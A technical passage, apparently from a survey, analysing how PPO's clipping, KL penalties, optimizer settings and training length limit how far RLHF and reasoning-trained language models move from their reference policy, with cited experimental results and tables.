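Clipping can remove a token's gradient, but it doesn't pull the token's probability ratio back into the clipping band. Lian (2025) notes in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that a policy far outside the band can have the same clipped objective value as one just past the edge.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, pointed out that the first gradient step on a batch, which the clip never affects, can carry the policy well outside the band. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. In their runs with a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios consistently exceeded 1 + ε. The average KL divergence between successive policies still stayed below 0.07, the limit they set for TRPO, an older algorithm that enforces such a limit explicitly.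 They argued that PPO's ability to keep successive policies close depends heavily on how the optimizer works and less on the clipped objective.

Wang and colleagues found a second way for ratios to move outside the clipping band. All actions share the same network weights, so gradients from other samples can push a ratio that is already outside the band further out, even when its own gradient is zero. The conditions for this held in 25 to 45 per cent of the million samples they checked, depending on the task. Momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later steps, can add to the effect. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all their tasks, although the nominal limit was 1.2.

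They also proved that the divergence between the old and new policies can be arbitrarily large even if the sampled action's ratio stays in the band. If a batch in the toy case contains only response A, the update could leave A at 0.90, raise B to almost 0.10 and push C toward zero. A's ratio would be exactly 1, but KL(π_old‖π) would grow without limit as C's probability approached zero. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens at each position, and a sampled response gives the ratio for only one of them.

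### How far the clip lets a policy travel

Suppose, generously to the clip, that every token in the vocabulary does keep its ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the ratios must average 1 under the old policy. The divergence is then largest when half the old probability belongs to tokens with a ratio of 1.2 and half to tokens with a ratio of 0.8:

KL(π‖π_old) = ½ (1.2 log 1.2 + 0.8 log 0.8) ≈ 0.02 nats per token

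The limit per token is close to ε²/2, or about 0.02 nats when ε = 0.2. Schulman and colleagues happened to measure the same figure after the first PPO update on a simulated hopping robot. For a response of 100 tokens, the limit is about 2 nats per iteration.

For small changes, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the distance between two policies. If every iteration moves the policy in the same direction, the distances add, and so do the square roots of the divergences. After 500 iterations, the total divergence would be (500 × √2)², or 500,000 nats.

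No model could go that far, because the approximation fails long before then. A token's log-probability can rise by at most log 1.2, about 0.18, per iteration. Over 500 iterations it can rise by at most 91 nats, which allows about 9,100 nats for the response. If the iterations moved in unrelated directions instead, their divergences would roughly add, giving 1,000 nats.

Even the smallest of these figures is far above the 6 and 10 nats at which Ziegler and colleagues held their policies. If every update moved the policy as far as the clip allows in the same direction, the policy could move 50 nats in five iterations. So when a run of several hundred iterations ends only a few tens of nats from the reference policy, the clip alone can't explain why it stayed that close. Either the typical update was much smaller than the clip allows, or successive updates partly cancelled, or the KL penalty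 pulled the policy back toward the reference.

### How slowly a rare token can grow

The picture changes for a single token that starts out very unlikely. If its probability can grow at most 1.2-fold per iteration, going from one in a million to one half takes

log(500,000) / log 1.2 ≈ 72 iterations

If a token's probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per iteration, it takes 22 iterations to rise from 0.01 to one half, and 9 to rise there from 0.1. A token with a probability above about 0.83 never reaches the upper clipping limit, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 1.

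The delay depends on how a response's low probability is spread across its tokens. A response can also have a probability of about one in a million because it contains 20 tokens with a probability of one half each. Raising the whole response's probability to one half then requires raising each token's probability only to 0.966, which takes four iterations. The clip acts on each token separately, so it mainly delays responses that depend on one or two very unlikely choices, such as an unusual first step in a proof.

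The calculation also assumes that the token grows only through its own samples. A rare token can rise faster when training lowers the probability of a common one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, which is inside the band, but the combined probability of the other tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.20. If each gains in proportion to its original probability, each becomes twenty times as likely in one iteration. The divergence is 0.43 nats, about 21 times the supposed maximum, because the clip constrained only the common token's ratio.

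### Preference training, where clipping rarely matters

Whether clipping affects a real run depends on how often ratios reach the edge of the band. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on human preferences about summaries and dialogue. They found that PPO clipped the loss less than 5 per cent of the time in each batch, on average, for every combination of model and dataset.

They then removed the clip from both the policy and the critic and saw no meaningful change in the reward curve. Next they dropped the ratio as well and set λ to 1, which turns PPO into a plain policy gradient method. If anything, reward improved slightly. Their explanation is that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens and changes slowly from one batch to the next, so the large, destructive updates that PPO was designed to prevent are rare.

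The clip therefore did not limit the reward in these runs. But the 5 per cent figure is an average over all tokens, so clipping could still have been frequent among the few rare tokens that matter most.

### Reasoning training, where it can bind

Clipping attracts more complaints in training on mathematical problems with checkable answers. One reason is that these runs often take more gradient steps per batch. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sampled 16 responses to each of 512 problems and made 16 gradient updates before sampling again. (It also omitted the KL penalty.)

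When the DAPO team first trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary GRPO, the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, fell quickly, and responses to the same problem became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which suggested that the clip was holding back unlikely tokens that might lead to new solutions. The team therefore raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, a change they call "Clip-Higher", and left the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it could drive tokens' probabilities to zero.

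Entropy stayed higher after the change, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics contest, rose from 36 to 38 per cent, a small part of the full system's improvement from 30 to 50 per cent. The team added its changes one after another, so the two-point gain may depend on their order. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared the higher limit with other remedies in GRPO training without a KL penalty, and found that all of them reduced the collapse in entropy to some degree.

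A limit of 1.28 is still tight for a very rare token, which would need 54 iterations instead of 72 to go from a probability of one in a million to one half. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed limit can work for both rare and common tokens. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.08 can gain only 0.016 per iteration. Letting it gain 0.4 would require an ε of about 5, which would place no upper limit on a token with probability 0.8.

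BandPO sets a limit on the divergence between the old and new policies, then calculates how far each token's probability can move within that limit. The simplest version uses total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If the limit is δ, a token with probability p can rise to p + δ. With δ = 0.05, a one-in-a-million token could reach one half in 10 iterations. The main experiments used a KL limit of 0.05, which has no such simple formula but also lets rare tokens rise far more than PPO's clipping does.

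Li and colleagues trained four models with GRPO and changed only the clipping. The table gives their average accuracy, in per cent, over 32 attempts at problems from three mathematics contests.

| Model | Ordinary clip | Upper limit of 1.28 | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
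| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

BandPO scored 2.4 to 4.4 points higher than the ordinary clip. Part of the gap for the 1.5B model arose because its runs with the ordinary clip repeatedly collapsed around step 340 of 800.

The methods differed in which tokens they clipped. On the 3B model, tokens with a probability below 0.2 that hit the upper limit made up about 20 per cent of all clipping under both fixed limits, and 60 per cent in the first 50 steps with the ordinary clip. BandPO reduced their share to nearly zero while clipping about as many tokens overall. Its entropy settled near 0.2, compared with 0.02 for the ordinary clip. The overall clipping rate, including Ahmadian and colleagues' 5 per cent, is therefore a poor measure of how much the clip affects learning.

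### A noisy test of divergence

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to PPO's clip using a single-sample estimate of how far the policy has moved. The total variation between the old and new next-token distributions is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, but the clip uses |ρ − 1| only for the token in the response. This estimate is especially misleading for rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100 has a ratio of 100, although it has gained less than 0.01 of the total probability.

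The proposed alternative, DPPO, uses an estimate of the divergence itself. Its simplest form blocks an update if the sampled token's probability has already changed by more than a set amount and the update would push it further. A more detailed version, which also tracks the 20 most likely tokens, performed about the same.

To find out how much the ordinary clip slows learning, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and switched the clip off for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Reward rose substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept entropy high but brought little gain in speed, while removing only the lower limit sped up early learning but later led to a collapse in entropy. One would not predict this difference from DAPO's reasoning. Removing both limits worked best. The 72-iteration calculation covers only the upper limit, so it accounts for only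 part of how the clip slows learning.

Other experiments in the same work show that some limit on the update is necessary. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a successful run should approach 100 per cent accuracy. DPPO nearly reached that level. Methods with no limit on the update improved at first and then collapsed, even with the very small learning rates common for language models.

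The collapse came from at most 0.5 per cent of updates, those on responses with negative advantages in which a token's probability had fallen by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates kept training stable.

This seems to contradict Ahmadian and colleagues, who removed the clip without harm. The settings differ in several ways, and Qi and colleagues emphasize one of them, a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that computes gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, and in the unrestrained runs this mismatch grew until training failed. When this happens, removing the clip can leave the policy further from the optimum than keeping it.

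DPPO also reached higher reward than GRPO, and did so faster, in two preference-training experiments with Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. So the form of the limit can matter outside mathematics too, at least for GRPO. But higher reward alone doesn't show a smaller optimality gap, because the policy may also have diverged further from the reference.

### A penalty in place of the clip

Another alternative keeps the gradient alive outside the band. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the clipped expression for each token with

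ρA − |A| (ρ − 1)² / (2ε)

This objective is highest at ρ = 1 + ε when the advantage is positive and at ρ = 1 − ε when it is negative. Beyond that point, its gradient reverses and pulls the ratio back, which PPO's clipping never does.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on mathematics and varied how many times they reused each batch. GRPO became unstable at about 8 passes and had collapsed in most configurations by 16. With the quadratic penalty, training stayed stable for more passes, although two of the three base models still broke down at 16. GRPO and the penalty method reached similar accuracy on most tests where both were stable.

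A preference-training experiment with Llama-3-8B compared the quadratic penalty with a clipped loss that used RLOO's advantages. The clipped runs gained reward quickly and produced longer and longer responses. They also lost more of the starting model's abilities. The average score on six general benchmarks fell from 60.3 to 53.1 with clipping and to 57.7 with the quadratic penalty. Removing the KL penalty toward the reference policy lowered these scores to 50.5 and 57.2, respectively. In this experiment, the choice between clipping and the quadratic penalty made more difference than removing the KL penalty. Part of the quadratic penalty's advantage may reflect slower learning, since it raised reward more gradually and the runs were not matched for how far the policy had moved.

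### Two anchors at once

Most RLHF runs use both a clip around the old policy and a KL penalty toward the reference policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the clip and the penalty increasingly conflict. In their account, each update must stay in the overlap between a region around the old policy and one around the reference policy. As the old policy moves away from the reference, the overlap shrinks and excludes high-reward policies.

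They propose a single objective with two KL penalties. It subtracts αβ KL(π‖π_ref) and (1 − α)β KL(π‖π_old) from the expected advantage, where α sets the balance between the anchors. If an algorithm solves this exactly, the next policy is proportional to

π_ref^α × π_old^(1−α) × exp(A/β)

It is as if there were one reference policy partway between the two anchors, which moves as training proceeds.

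We can find where repeated updates of this kind converge by setting the new and old policies equal. Since advantage and reward differ only by a constant for each prompt, this gives a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/(αβ)), which is the KL-regularized optimum for a penalty coefficient of αβ. The penalty toward the old policy slows convergence to this optimum but doesn't change it. In the toy case with β = 1 and α = 0.5, the first iteration gives (0.739, 0.201, 0.061), and later ones approach (0.426, 0.315, 0.259), the optimum for β = 0.5.

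A KL penalty discourages distance from the reference policy without capping it, and the old policy changes with every iteration. A series of small steps can therefore reach a distant policy if the added reward outweighs the penalty, which weakens the argument about a shrinking overlap. Keeping the model close to both the old policy and the reference policy can still make this movement slow.

He and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of helpful dialogue, adding the second penalty to PPO with and without the usual clip.

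| Method | Average reward | Wins against the reference policy | Wins against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Two penalties, no clip | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Two penalties and clip | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

Once the second penalty was in place, the clip made little difference. The improvement over standard PPO may partly reflect a weaker pull toward the reference policy, αβ instead of β. But if, as He and colleagues report, the new versions also earned more reward at the same KL divergence, the weaker pull can't be the whole explanation. It would only move a fully optimized policy along the frontier of reward against KL divergence, so standard PPO must have been below that frontier.

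The final method, DAR, replaces the PPO loss with weighted imitation of the model's own best responses. Averaged over three tasks, it won 92.4 per cent of comparisons with the reference policy, against 85.2 per cent for GRPO and 78.8 per cent for PPO. The plots of DAR's reward against divergence are harder to interpret, because the divergence shown is a mixture of the distances to the two anchors, not the full distance to the reference policy. With α = 0, which removes the fixed anchor, DAR produced needlessly long responses, and 8 per cent of them never ended.

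### When the clip leaves a policy short of the optimum

At π*, a response's log-probability exceeds its value under the reference policy by r/β − log Z. If the whole increase has to come from one token, and that token grows only through its own samples and within the band, the number of iterations is at least

(r/β − log Z) / log(1 + ε)

For response C in the toy case, this is 18 iterations with β = 0.5 and 25 with β = 0.25. A smaller β requires a larger change and therefore more iterations, but the number is limited because no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at one in a million needs at most 76 iterations at full speed, however small β is. In a run of several hundred iterations, a delay of that size would not leave a lasting gap.

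The delay becomes serious when the token seldom appears. Several gradient steps on one lucky response could raise a rare token's probability many times over without a clip, but with the clip, the token's own samples stop raising its probability after a 20 per cent gain, so it is still almost as rare in the next batch. If it appears in only one iteration out of ten, 76 iterations become 760. The clip causes no shortfall when a run takes one gradient step per batch. It is most likely to cause one when the run reuses each batch for many gradient steps, good responses depend on a few very unlikely tokens, and the run is too short for those tokens to appear repeatedly.

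Clipping may bias where the policy settles as well as delay its arrival, and more iterations would fix only the delay. With a perfect critic, every advantage is zero at π*, so the clip has no effect there, but in practice advantage estimates are noisy. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Park and colleagues that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it. With symmetric limits the first effect is stronger, so entropy falls even when the rewards are random. A policy that had reached π* could therefore drift toward a narrower set of responses, and longer training would move it further from π*.

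## How many updates a training run makes and how far they can move a model

If the clip doesn't keep trained policies near the reference policy, they may stay there partly because of how many responses a run samples, how many gradient steps it takes on them, and how large each step is.

### Published runs and how they ended

The table below starts with training on human preferences, including Ziegler and colleagues' story and summary tasks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used larger models for Reddit summaries, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced that work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, and *Llama 2* (2023) described Meta's open chat models. Two smaller projects, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) and *Aligning Large Language Models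 through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), used language models for some or all of the preference judgments.

The last two rows cover reasoning runs on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three models of similar or smaller size.

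Most of the update counts follow from the other settings. A dash marks a setting missing from the main text of the paper.

| Run | Responses | Batch | Inner epochs | Gradient updates | Learning rate | β | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, stories | 2 million | 1,024 | 4 | 7,800 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | adjusted to hold KL at 6 or 10 nats | fixed budget |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 2 million | 512 | 4 | 15,600 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 or 0.03 | fixed budget |
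| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 1.3B | 1 million | 512 | 4 | at least 7,800 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, falling | 0.05 | fixed budget |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 6.7B | 1 million | 256 | 4 | at least 15,600 | 7 × 10⁻⁶, falling | 0.05 | fixed budget |
| InstructGPT | 256,000 | 512 | 1 | 4,000 | several, from 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | fixed budget, then choice by human ratings |
| *Llama 2* | 100,000–200,000 | 512 | 1 | 1,600–3,200 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 or 0.005 | evaluation on held-out prompts |
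| *AlpacaFarm* | 200,000 | 512 | 2 | 1,560 | 10⁻⁵, falling to 0 | 0.02 or 0.002 | early stopping within a fixed schedule |
| *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* | 80,000 | 512 | 4 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶, falling slightly | 0.05 | fixed budget |
| *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | 1 million | 512 | 4 | 7,800 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, falling | 0.05 | fixed budget |
| Khatri and colleagues, largest 8B run | over 15 million | 2,048 prompts | 1 | 7,400 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | no penalty | compute budget |
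| Wei and colleagues | – | – | – | at least 500 | – | – | accuracy levelled off |

Most of these runs ended at a budget fixed in advance, and none ended because the policy had reached a set distance from the reference.

Researchers often chose training budgets for practical reasons. *AlpacaFarm* tuned its settings partly to fit runs within a tight compute budget. Performance usually peaked very early in its 390 iterations, and the best β depended on the early-stopping rule. One PPO iteration of the 70-billion-parameter *Llama 2* model took about 330 seconds, so 400 iterations took roughly a day and a half.

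OpenAI also tried doubling InstructGPT's training budget to 512,000 responses. The longer run did not improve the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and its scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks fell slightly below GPT-3's. The training set had only about 31,000 distinct prompts, and OpenAI left open whether more prompts or a larger model would change the result. OpenAI judged the longer run by the model's quality, so the training objective J could still have been rising when training stopped.

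### What reusing a batch changes

With one inner epoch, each response contributes to a single gradient step, but steps after the first in a batch can still be off-policy. InstructGPT and Llama 2 split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches, so the policy had already been updated seven times before the step on the last one. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps on each batch, using every response in each step. The synthetic-feedback run used 16 minibatches and four inner epochs, for 64 updates between rounds of sampling.

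Taking few steps per batch keeps the probability ratios near 1 and the advantages roughly accurate for the current policy, but the model learns less from each response. For every 1,000 responses, the synthetic-feedback run made 125 updates and InstructGPT made 16.

Training on moderately old data seems to do little harm. Khatri and colleagues compared a setup that generates a batch and then updates the policy on it with one that keeps generating while the weights change. Both reached similar final accuracy, but the continuous setup used less compute. It worked best when the trainer could run up to eight updates ahead of the generator.

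There is also some evidence that the number of updates limits progress. In human evaluations, InstructGPT models trained with minibatches of 32 responses did slightly better than those trained with minibatches of 64, which give half as many updates. OpenAI still used 64 because it made better use of the hardware. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that larger batches sped up generation by up to 2.29 times. They also shortened the time to a target reward by up to 29 per cent when the learning rate was retuned, but lengthened it otherwise, probably because they gave fewer updates of about the same size from the same number of responses.

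Some PPO software has a further safeguard that is easy to mistake for early stopping. After each inner epoch, it estimates the KL divergence between the old policy and the current one. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software skips the remaining inner epochs, samples a new batch and continues training. This limits the change in each iteration, but like the clip, it measures change from an old policy that is replaced at every iteration, so only ending the whole run fixes the final distance from the reference policy. With a threshold of 0.01 nats per token, the policy could still move about 1 nat per iteration on a 100-token response, for as many iterations as the run lasts.

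### How far Adam can move a weight

Nearly all of these runs used the Adam optimizer or its close variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then changes the weight by

η m / (√v + c)

where η is the learning rate and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, m equals √v in size, and the weight moves by η however large or small the gradient is. A thousand steps at η = 10⁻⁶ can therefore move a weight by about 10⁻³ at most. If the gradient's sign varies at random, the steps mostly cancel, and the expected net movement is nearer √1000 × 10⁻⁶, or 3 × 10⁻⁵.

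The limit is approximate because a large gradient after a series of small ones can produce a step bigger than η. But with the averaging rates that InstructGPT and Llama 2 used, a step can't exceed about 1.2η.

Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives the furthest each weight could move in a run. This maximum was about 0.11 for Ziegler and colleagues, 0.06 for the Reddit summaries after allowing for the falling learning rate, and 0.01 for InstructGPT at its lowest learning rate. It was 0.004 for Khatri and colleagues' largest run and 0.002 to 0.003 for Llama 2. Much lower learning rates in later runs reduced the maximum by a factor of 30 or more, although those runs did not always make fewer updates.

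Llama 2's other settings probably tightened the limit further. Its constant c was 10⁻⁵, and the software scaled any gradient longer than 1 down to that length. If the length covers all 7 billion weights of the smallest model, as is usual, the typical gradient on one weight is at most 1/√(7 × 10⁹), or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The constant is then almost as large as √v, so the average step is at most about 55 per cent of the learning rate, or about 27 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues set c to 10⁻¹⁵ to avoid this kind of problem.

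A small change in the weights can still have a large effect on the output. Suppose a unit in a network adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1, with weights of about 0.016, so that its output is typically about 1. If every weight moves by 0.001, the output changes by about 4 when each movement is in the direction that matches its input, and by about 0.06 when the directions are random. So the Adam estimate limits how quickly the weights can move, but gives no useful limit on the KL divergence.

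Raising the learning rate to move a model further can destabilize training. In the InstructGPT experiments without added pretraining data, every run with a learning rate above 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the rate from a typical 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ in training with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where software checks the answers. Training became less stable, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest fell by roughly 30 per cent.

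### Few changed weights, or changes too small to record

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5 to 30 per cent of a model's weights. Training only those weights gave the same performance as training all of them, and nearly the same final values. Runs with different random seeds, datasets and algorithms changed many of the same weights. The paper's proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on text the model already tends to produce, so the model needs to change little.

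Rounding is an alternative explanation. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so its values near 0.016 are about 0.00012 apart, and a step of 10⁻⁶ is far too small to reach the next one. If the software stores weights only in this format, it can round away every such step, no matter how many the run takes.

Many systems avoid that loss by accumulating updates in a 32-bit copy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But comparing saved 16-bit weights would still miss small changes. Suppose training moves every weight near 0.016 by 10⁻⁶ in a random direction 1,000 times. Only about a fifth of those weights would end up with a different 16-bit value, even though all of them had moved. That fraction is within the reported range of 5 to 30 per cent.

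The overlap between runs doesn't show whether the weights that appear unchanged stayed still, because rounding could also produce it. Small weights register changes more easily because 16-bit values are closer together near zero, and two runs from the same model start with the same small weights. Comparing 32-bit copies of the weights would be a better test, because it would show movement that 16-bit rounding hides.

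*Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that storing weights in 32 bits improved reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that rounding can hold training back. In fp16, the older 16-bit format, values near 0.016 are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ apart. A step at the 6.7-billion-parameter model's learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ is less than half that spacing, so rounding would usually leave the weight unchanged.

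### A direct test of an unfinished run

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether their usual training budget was enough to reach the optimum. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model continued book excerpts for 24 tokens, and the reward was a product-review classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. Since they could compute this reward for any text, they sampled many continuations from the starting model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the optimal reward at each KL divergence.

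After 2 million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, PPO's policies earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence. Further training largely closed the gap. This is strong evidence that too few updates caused most of the shortfall in this task, since a weak optimizer or a network unable to represent π* would not have closed it so easily.

The comparison also shows that a policy that has not finished training can be inefficient as well as too close to its reference. These policies had moved as far from the reference as the optimal policies they were compared with, but some of that movement had not increased reward. The test covers only a small model, short texts and divergences at which sampling could still estimate the optimum.

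### Reward curves and their ceilings

For larger models, researchers instead ask whether reward is still rising with compute. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the initial score, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. A larger B makes the curve steeper. With B = 2, a run has made 90 per cent of the possible gain when C is three times C_mid, and 99 per cent when C is ten times C_mid.

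They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. Over the remaining 50,000 hours, the score followed the prediction closely and levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out more of the early training.

A successful prediction of the plateau does not make the plateau an optimum. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs suggest an error margin of only about 0.02. The starting model, problems and reward were the same, and there was no KL penalty, so the objective had the same maximum in both cases. The lower plateau was therefore a limit of the training method. (The scores come from held-out problems, so part of the difference could lie in how well training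 generalized.)

Changing the loss function also moved the ceiling. Runs with larger batches or longer responses learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling, so a run that leads early may not finish highest. How advantages were normalized made little difference to the ceiling.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used the same type of curve but could not estimate the ceiling reliably, because reaching the plateau in every configuration would have required much more compute. Its analysis therefore covers only the range where reward was still rising, and the runs were deliberately stopped before the plateau.

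*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives an S-shaped curve from a mathematical model of training and points out that the curve's fitted ceiling need not equal the reward that training approaches at a fixed β. The curve approximates only a limited stretch of training, and even a good fit to that stretch can be compatible with many different endpoints.

The learning-rate schedule can also flatten the reward curve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, its 2024 reproduction and *AlpacaFarm* all lowered the learning rate during training. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the last tenth of the updates accounts for only 1 per cent of the total possible movement. Reward would then level off at the end of almost any run, whether or not the policy was near π*.

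Average reward also excludes the KL penalty, so J can rise while average reward stays the same. This happens when the policy undoes changes that increased divergence without increasing reward.

### Extrapolating past the trained weights

Another test moves the weights further without any more training. If θ₀ is the starting model and θ₁ a trained checkpoint, the extrapolated weights are

θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), with α > 1

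At a maximum of the training objective, no small step improves the objective, including a step further along the line from θ₀ to θ₁. If such a step does improve it, training stopped before making all the gains available in that direction.

Wang and colleagues tried this with checkpoints from DeepScaleR, an open reasoning run. Extrapolating from step 300 improved accuracy on the 2024 AIME up to about the position predicted for step 900, and accuracy fell beyond that. So at step 300, the model could go roughly three times as far in the same direction before the errors in that direction outweighed the benefit.

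A further experiment alternated ordinary training with extrapolation. In one schedule, the model trained for 20 steps, and the average change per step was then repeated for the next 100. After 180 real training steps, the model scored above 38 per cent on the AIME, a level that standard training took 1,100 steps to reach. A higher learning rate had damaged training, so the benefit probably came from averaging. Averaging over many steps tends to cancel the random parts of the updates, so extrapolation mainly enlarges what remains.

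Wei and colleagues used the first 15 to 20 per cent of a 500-step run to predict its final weights. Their method, RELEX, finds the main direction of change in each weight matrix, fits a straight line to the movement along that direction and extends the line. They compared it with Zheng and colleagues' ExPO, which multiplies the whole change in the weights by a fixed factor. The table gives percentage accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

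| Model | Before training | Full GRPO run | ExPO | RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.4 |

RELEX mostly matches the full run, so these results show that the early checkpoints could still improve, but not that the full run could. There is less evidence about longer runs. Wei and colleagues report continued improvement when they extrapolated from the first 50 steps to as far as step 1,000, twice the length of the actual run. Wang and colleagues compared standard training with their alternating schedule, which uses extrapolation, at 1,200 real steps, when they say training had converged. Standard training averaged 45.9 per cent over four benchmarks and the alternating schedule averaged 46.8 per cent, although its coding score was about a point lower.

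Both groups attribute these results to the nearly straight path the weights follow. Wang and colleagues fitted a line to each weight's value over time and found that it typically explained about 80 per cent of the variation, compared with about 40 per cent in supervised fine-tuning. The result held for several models and algorithms, and when they replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. They attribute the nearly straight path to noisy rewards, which let only the most frequent successful patterns affect the weights consistently.

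Some apparent straightness would occur by chance, since a line fitted to a pure random walk explains about 44 per cent of its variation on average. The 80 per cent for reinforcement learning therefore indicates a real drift, but the figure for supervised fine-tuning does not. Wei and colleagues first select the main direction of movement and then fit a line to it. Their fits explain over 98 per cent of the variation for most matrices, but the same procedure applied to a random walk in many dimensions gives about 96 per cent. The accuracy of the extrapolated models is therefore better evidence of a steady direction than the quality of the fit.

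A steady drift in the weights late in a run suggests that the policy has not settled at an optimum, where the average gradient would be zero, but weights can also drift in directions that barely affect the output.

When the objective includes a KL penalty, a gain in reward from extrapolation is even weaker evidence of an optimality gap, because reward can keep rising as the policy moves past π*. For single-token responses, multiplying the change in log-probabilities by α and renormalizing turns the optimum for β into the optimum for β/α. If the toy policy is already at π* for β = 0.5, doubling the change gives the optimum for β = 0.25. Its expected reward rises from 0.83 to 1.81, but J at the original β falls from 0.374 to about −0.03. An extrapolation test can therefore reveal an optimality gap in such a run only if it subtracts the KL penalty for the extra divergence.

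## Prompts and responses on which learning stalls

Reward curves and extrapolation tests describe a whole run, but PPO changes the policy more on some prompts than on others. The gradient is largest on prompts where the policy already produces both good and bad responses, and nearly zero where all its likely responses score the same. On prompts where the gradient is nearly zero, the policy can stay close to the reference policy for the entire run, even if π* is far away.

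### The push on each response

A language model turns scores called logits into probabilities with the softmax function, π(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_y′). To keep the algebra short, suppose that each response to a prompt has its own logit z_y. Raising z_y by a small amount d raises π(y) by π(y)(1 − π(y))d and lowers the probability of every other response y′ by π(y)π(y′)d. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the softmax policy gradient:

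∂E[r] / ∂z_y = π(y) (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the mean reward under the current policy. The push on a response is therefore its advantage times its probability. With a KL penalty, the formula is the same except that the reward after deduction replaces r, and its mean, J, replaces r̄.

At the start of the toy case, r̄ is 0.11 and no deduction applies.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Push on the logit |
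|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.099 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.080 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.019 |

Training pushes B about four times as hard as C, although C has twice the reward. To reach the optimum for β = 0.5, C needs the larger push, because its probability has to grow 26-fold and B's only 3.5-fold.

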